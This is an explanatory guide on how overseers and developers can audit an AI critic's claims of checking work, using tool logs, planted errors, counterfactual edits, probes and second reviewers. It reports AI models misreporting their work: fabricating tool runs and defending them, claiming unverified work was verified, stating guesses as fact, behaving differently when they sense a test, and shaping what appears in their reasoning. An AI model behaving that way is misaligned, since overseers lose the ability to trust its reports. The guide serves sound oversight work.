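Two further quick checks are to search a Lean proof for the word "sorry" and to see whether it rests on extra axioms. The AI Architect explains that "sorry" marks a step that the writer assumed instead of proving. In a discussion on the Lean community forum, people expect the faults in a doubtful proof to be a changed theorem statement and added axioms, and one suggests keeping the target statement in a separate file that uses only Lean's standard mathematical library. Lean's kernel can also have faults, and Xena links to a report on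 a soundness bug, the kind that could let a false proof through.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting or who deserves credit for it. The AI Architect describes ten AI proofs with no "sorry" (a placeholder for a missing proof), in which two mathematicians recognised their own arguments.

Until recently, formal proof took too much work for this kind of audit. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. When a critique concerns a new proof, asking for a formal version and reading its statement may now be a better use of an overseer's time than reading a longer critique.

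### Comparing claims with tool logs

If a critic ran code, the software that runs its tools should have a record of it. The auditor needs that record rather than the model's own account, because models can write convincing imitations of tool calls and their results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model), covers prompts that called for tools the model didn't have. Earlier Claude models often wrote out a tool call and its result as if a shell or database had responded. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing things on only 26.0% of these prompts, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview.

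The best-known case dates from April 2025, when the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code even though it had no tool to run it. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. It tended to defend these claims when users questioned them, so asking a model whether it ran something is a poor substitute for checking a log.

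Newer models have tools, and their false claims are often harder to spot because they did do something. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the part of Anthropic's June 2026 system card that covers 886 sessions of everyday work by a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5. In 16 cases, the model claimed that work was finished or verified when it wasn't. In another 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact. Three of the examples need different comparisons with the log:

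| What the model reported | What it had done | What the auditor has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that could let one customer's requests use another's credentials | Opened a session to investigate and did nothing in it | Is there any event at all? |
| A changed workflow was "verified end-to-end" | Ran four kinds of offline check but never the workflow | Do the events cover everything in the claim? |
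| A code change was "verified by tonight's run" | Changed the code again after the run | Did the run come after the last change? |

An automatic search for missing events would catch only the first of these examples. All four offline checks had actually been run, but the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. In a fourth example, the model checked one type of error six minutes after a software release and reported "no error signal at all". About a million requests turned out to be affected.

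If the 16 cases came from 16 different sessions, they make up 1.8% of the total. The true rate may be higher, because Claude itself did the screening and a false claim that nobody challenged is easy to miss. Anthropic also lists the fabrication of potentially security-relevant information among the most concerning behaviours it saw when its staff first used the model. The agents in these sessions were doing tasks, not reviewing other systems' work as critics do, but "I verified this" is the same kind of claim in both settings.

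Recent results on how honestly models report their work are encouraging. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test from the June system card in which 4.6% of the new model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The same card reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was also unusually good at controlling what appears in its private reasoning, so a developer who read that reasoning instead of comparing logs would be relying on text the model can shape.

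A log can show that a critic opened a file, but not how well it checked the file. In the code review experiments described earlier, critics opened the right file far more often than they found the bug. A missing event also doesn't mean the critic skipped a check if that check needs no tool. The critic could have subtracted 35 from 288 without running anything, but it would have had to run code to do so "in Python".

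### Planting errors

A log usually has no event that would confirm a statement like "I recomputed every line." The auditor can test the statement by giving the critic work with known errors, called seeded errors, and counting how many it misses.

Suppose an auditor has 100 correct arithmetic solutions like the pens one. In each, the auditor changes the result of one randomly chosen line and updates the later lines to match. In the pens solution, 253 would become 264, and the final answer would be 24 pens per school. If the later lines were left unchanged, a critic could notice that two lines disagree without recomputing either. The auditor counts an error as caught only if the critique names the altered line and gives the right value.

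If the critic misses none of the 100, its true miss rate could still be above zero. A critic with miss rate *p* catches all of *n* errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 100 errors that gives 2.95%, or about 3%. Any critic with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The bound depends heavily on the number of errors:

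| Errors planted | Errors missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The claim was about every line, so the position of the errors matters too. If the solutions have ten lines each and the 100 errors are spread evenly, only ten are on the last line. A critic that skips the last line a quarter of the time could still catch all ten.

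Now suppose that the critic misses 40. Its miss rate is then probably between 30% and 50%, so the claim that it competently recomputes every line is false. It may have skipped the calculations or done them badly. To find out which, the auditor can give it the 40 missed calculations without a solution attached. If it gets 39 right, it can do them, and during the review it most likely either didn't redo those lines or was swayed by the number on the page.

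The critic should also review the 100 original solutions, because a critic that rejects everything may miss no errors, and only its reviews of correct work will reveal the problem.

Even a perfect score shows only that the critic handles errors like the planted ones. Suppose that the critic misses 3% of arithmetic slips but 80% of cases where a solution misreads the question, and that 60% of real errors are slips and 40% are misreadings. Its overall miss rate is

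0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 80% ≈ 34%

and a test with arithmetic errors would never have revealed it. The type of error does make a difference in practice. In Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, an experiment on models that audit reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93% of planted errors that swapped one number for another, but 81% of those that rewrote a step more substantially. It also did better on steps full of symbols than on steps in ordinary language. There were only 37 of the larger rewrites, so the exact gap is uncertain.

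The critic may also have caught the errors without redoing the full calculation. For example, 288 − 35 must end in 3, which is enough to reject 264. A low miss rate supports the claim that the critic can detect such errors, but it is evidence of full recomputation only to the extent that the errors were hard to find another way.

A critic may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's finding that, in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those transcripts weren't arithmetic reviews, but a critic checking arithmetic may also respond to signs of a test. Planted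 errors are therefore more informative when they are mixed with ordinary work and not reused so often that a model learns them.

### Changing one result

Auditors can seed errors to test whether a critic finds mistakes. As described earlier, they can also test whether a written check determined the verdict by taking flawed work the critic correctly rejected, changing the check's result, and letting the critic continue to see whether its verdict changes.

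Suppose the critic writes "288 − 35 = 253, but the solution has 264". The auditor cuts the critique off there and generates 50 continuations, of which 48 reject the solution. The auditor then changes the critic's sentence to "288 − 35 = 264, as in the solution", and only 6 of 50 continuations reject it. The effect is 48/50 − 6/50 = 0.84, so the verdict depends heavily on the written result.

But this doesn't show that the critic performed the subtraction, because a critic that had copied 253 from an answer key would react the same way. The test is therefore most useful after a replay or a seeded test has shown that the critic's stated results are real.

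### Reading internal states

If a critic performs a check without writing it down, the only trace is in its activations. An auditor could train a probe on many subtraction problems with wrong solutions, so that it learns to recover the correct result rather than the written one. If the probe then recovers 253 from the critic's activations on the flawed pens solution, the critic probably did the subtraction. A failure to recover 253 would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

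Developers already use internal readings, though less specifically. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the April system card, reports that interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while a model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. In the procedure cheema describes, an investigator with such tools reviews each transcript, and an AI judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to something the model did.

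A developer could do the same for critics and look for signs of concealment near sentences such as "I verified every step". This could help the developer choose which critiques to examine, but it would be weak evidence against any one of them, because the signs may reflect the topic of the work, such as when the critic is reviewing code that hides something.

### Asking a second reviewer

When there are too many critiques for people to audit, a second AI model can review them much faster. DeepSeek used one to train its critic. However, a reviewer that sees only the text can't determine what the first model did. It can assess whether each step follows and whether anything is missing, but current evidence suggests that it is bad at finding what is missing.

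Mittal and Arike started with 450 solutions to competition maths problems in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. To test whether AI judges notice broken logic, they had a model replace one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible version that didn't follow from the previous step. To test whether judges notice gaps, they deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. These are the results when the judges read whole solutions:

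| Judge | Reports an error in a broken solution | Names the right step | Reports an error in a sound solution | Completeness score with 70% of middle steps gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 2.91 |

The results in the first column look less impressive alongside those in the third. Suppose that 10 of 100 critiques contain a broken step and that o4-mini audits them with these error rates. It would flag about 9 of the 10 broken critiques and about 36 of the 90 sound ones, so only a fifth of its flags would be right. It would name the right step in about 7 of the broken ones. When the judges named the wrong step, they tended to pick one that came too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

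The judges raised fewer false alarms when they saw a single step with the steps before it. In that setting, GPT-4.1 rejected about 11% of sound steps and caught 83% of broken ones, while o4-mini rejected about 10% and caught 92%. This supports asking a second reviewer about one doubtful check at a time. Long critiques would still be a problem, because a 10% false alarm rate on each of 13 steps would produce at least one false alarm in about three-quarters of sound solutions if the errors were independent.

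The completeness scores matter more for the question of length. Deleting 70% of the middle steps from a typical 13-step solution removes six steps, yet the judges still gave about 3 out of 4, compared with a reference score of 2.17. The reference score came from GPT-4.1, which in this case could see the full solution and the deleted steps, so it isn't a human standard. A competent reader can also bridge some gaps in a maths solution. But the judges' scores barely tracked which solutions had lost more. All three judges would probably give a good mark to a critique that reads smoothly but skips the decisive check.

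These judges are 2025 models that followed one fixed prompt per task and read solutions instead of critiques. Newer auditors may do much better. The experiment also measures whether the text is logically sound, and a post-hoc rationalisation can be logically sound too.

Several reviews are often better than one. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of those steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting doesn't always help, as Pandit and colleagues found with olympiad problems.

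Rahman and colleagues also found that showing the reviewer the correct final answer produced slightly worse training data than voting. They attribute this to the reviewer anchoring on the answer, accepting flawed steps that lead to a right answer and faulting sound steps that lead to a wrong one. For the same reason, a second reviewer probably shouldn't see the critic's verdict before judging the checks.

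Kong and colleagues used a stricter rule and accepted a proof only if all eight of their verifier's passes accepted it. If each pass misses an error 60% of the time, and the passes are independent, all eight miss it only 0.6⁸ = 1.7% of the time. However, a 5% false alarm rate per pass rises to 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. The real gain will also be smaller because passes by one model miss some of the same errors. Using different models helps. In the single-step test by Mittal and Arike, the three judges often missed different errors, and together they could have caught more than 98%.

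### A plan for an overseer who sees only the text

1. Mark every sentence that states a check, and cross out those that give no result anyone could contradict.
2. List the parts of the work for which the critique gives no specific result, and read those parts first. AI reviewers are bad at noticing gaps, and people are too.
3. Redo the checks that would change the decision, plus a few at random, before looking at the critic's results. One false result is a reason to distrust the other checks of the same kind.
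4. For anything the critic says it ran, ask for the code and run it. If nobody can supply the code, treat the run as if it never happened. For a formal proof, read the theorem statement and have someone compile the code.
5. If possible, submit a copy of the work with one or two errors planted in it. Catching them proves little, but a single miss refutes "I correctly recomputed every line".

Replaying the stated checks takes minutes for a short calculation and perhaps an afternoon for a long report. It can show that particular results are right, but not that the critic obtained them by checking. If the results hold up, that justifies trust in the parts the overseer replayed and only modest trust in the rest.

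### A plan for a developer with full access

1. Record tool use outside the model, and make the critic attach the relevant event to every claim that it ran or opened something. Software can flag claims with no event, and with events older than the last change. People should sample the rest to see whether the events cover what the critic claims.
2. Build a set of seeded errors for each kind of mistake that matters, with about 300 per kind if the aim is to show a miss rate below 1%. Include untouched copies, mix everything into ordinary work, and replace the errors regularly.
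3. Grade the critic's reasons on this set as well as its verdicts. A second reviewer is much more reliable here, because the developer can give it the planted error to compare against.
4. Where the critic catches an error, change the result of the check that caught it and measure how often the verdict follows. Change any backup checks at the same time.
5. Use probes and other internal readings to decide which critiques people should examine, and to look for checks that the critic performed without writing them down.
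6. Keep some of these tests out of training. A critic that earns rewards for passing an audit may learn to satisfy the audit, and the developer then needs a test that the critic has never trained on.

The log comparison is the cheapest item and should come first. A developer with a limited budget should fund planted errors before probes, because internal readings are the most expensive item and currently provide the weakest evidence about any single check.
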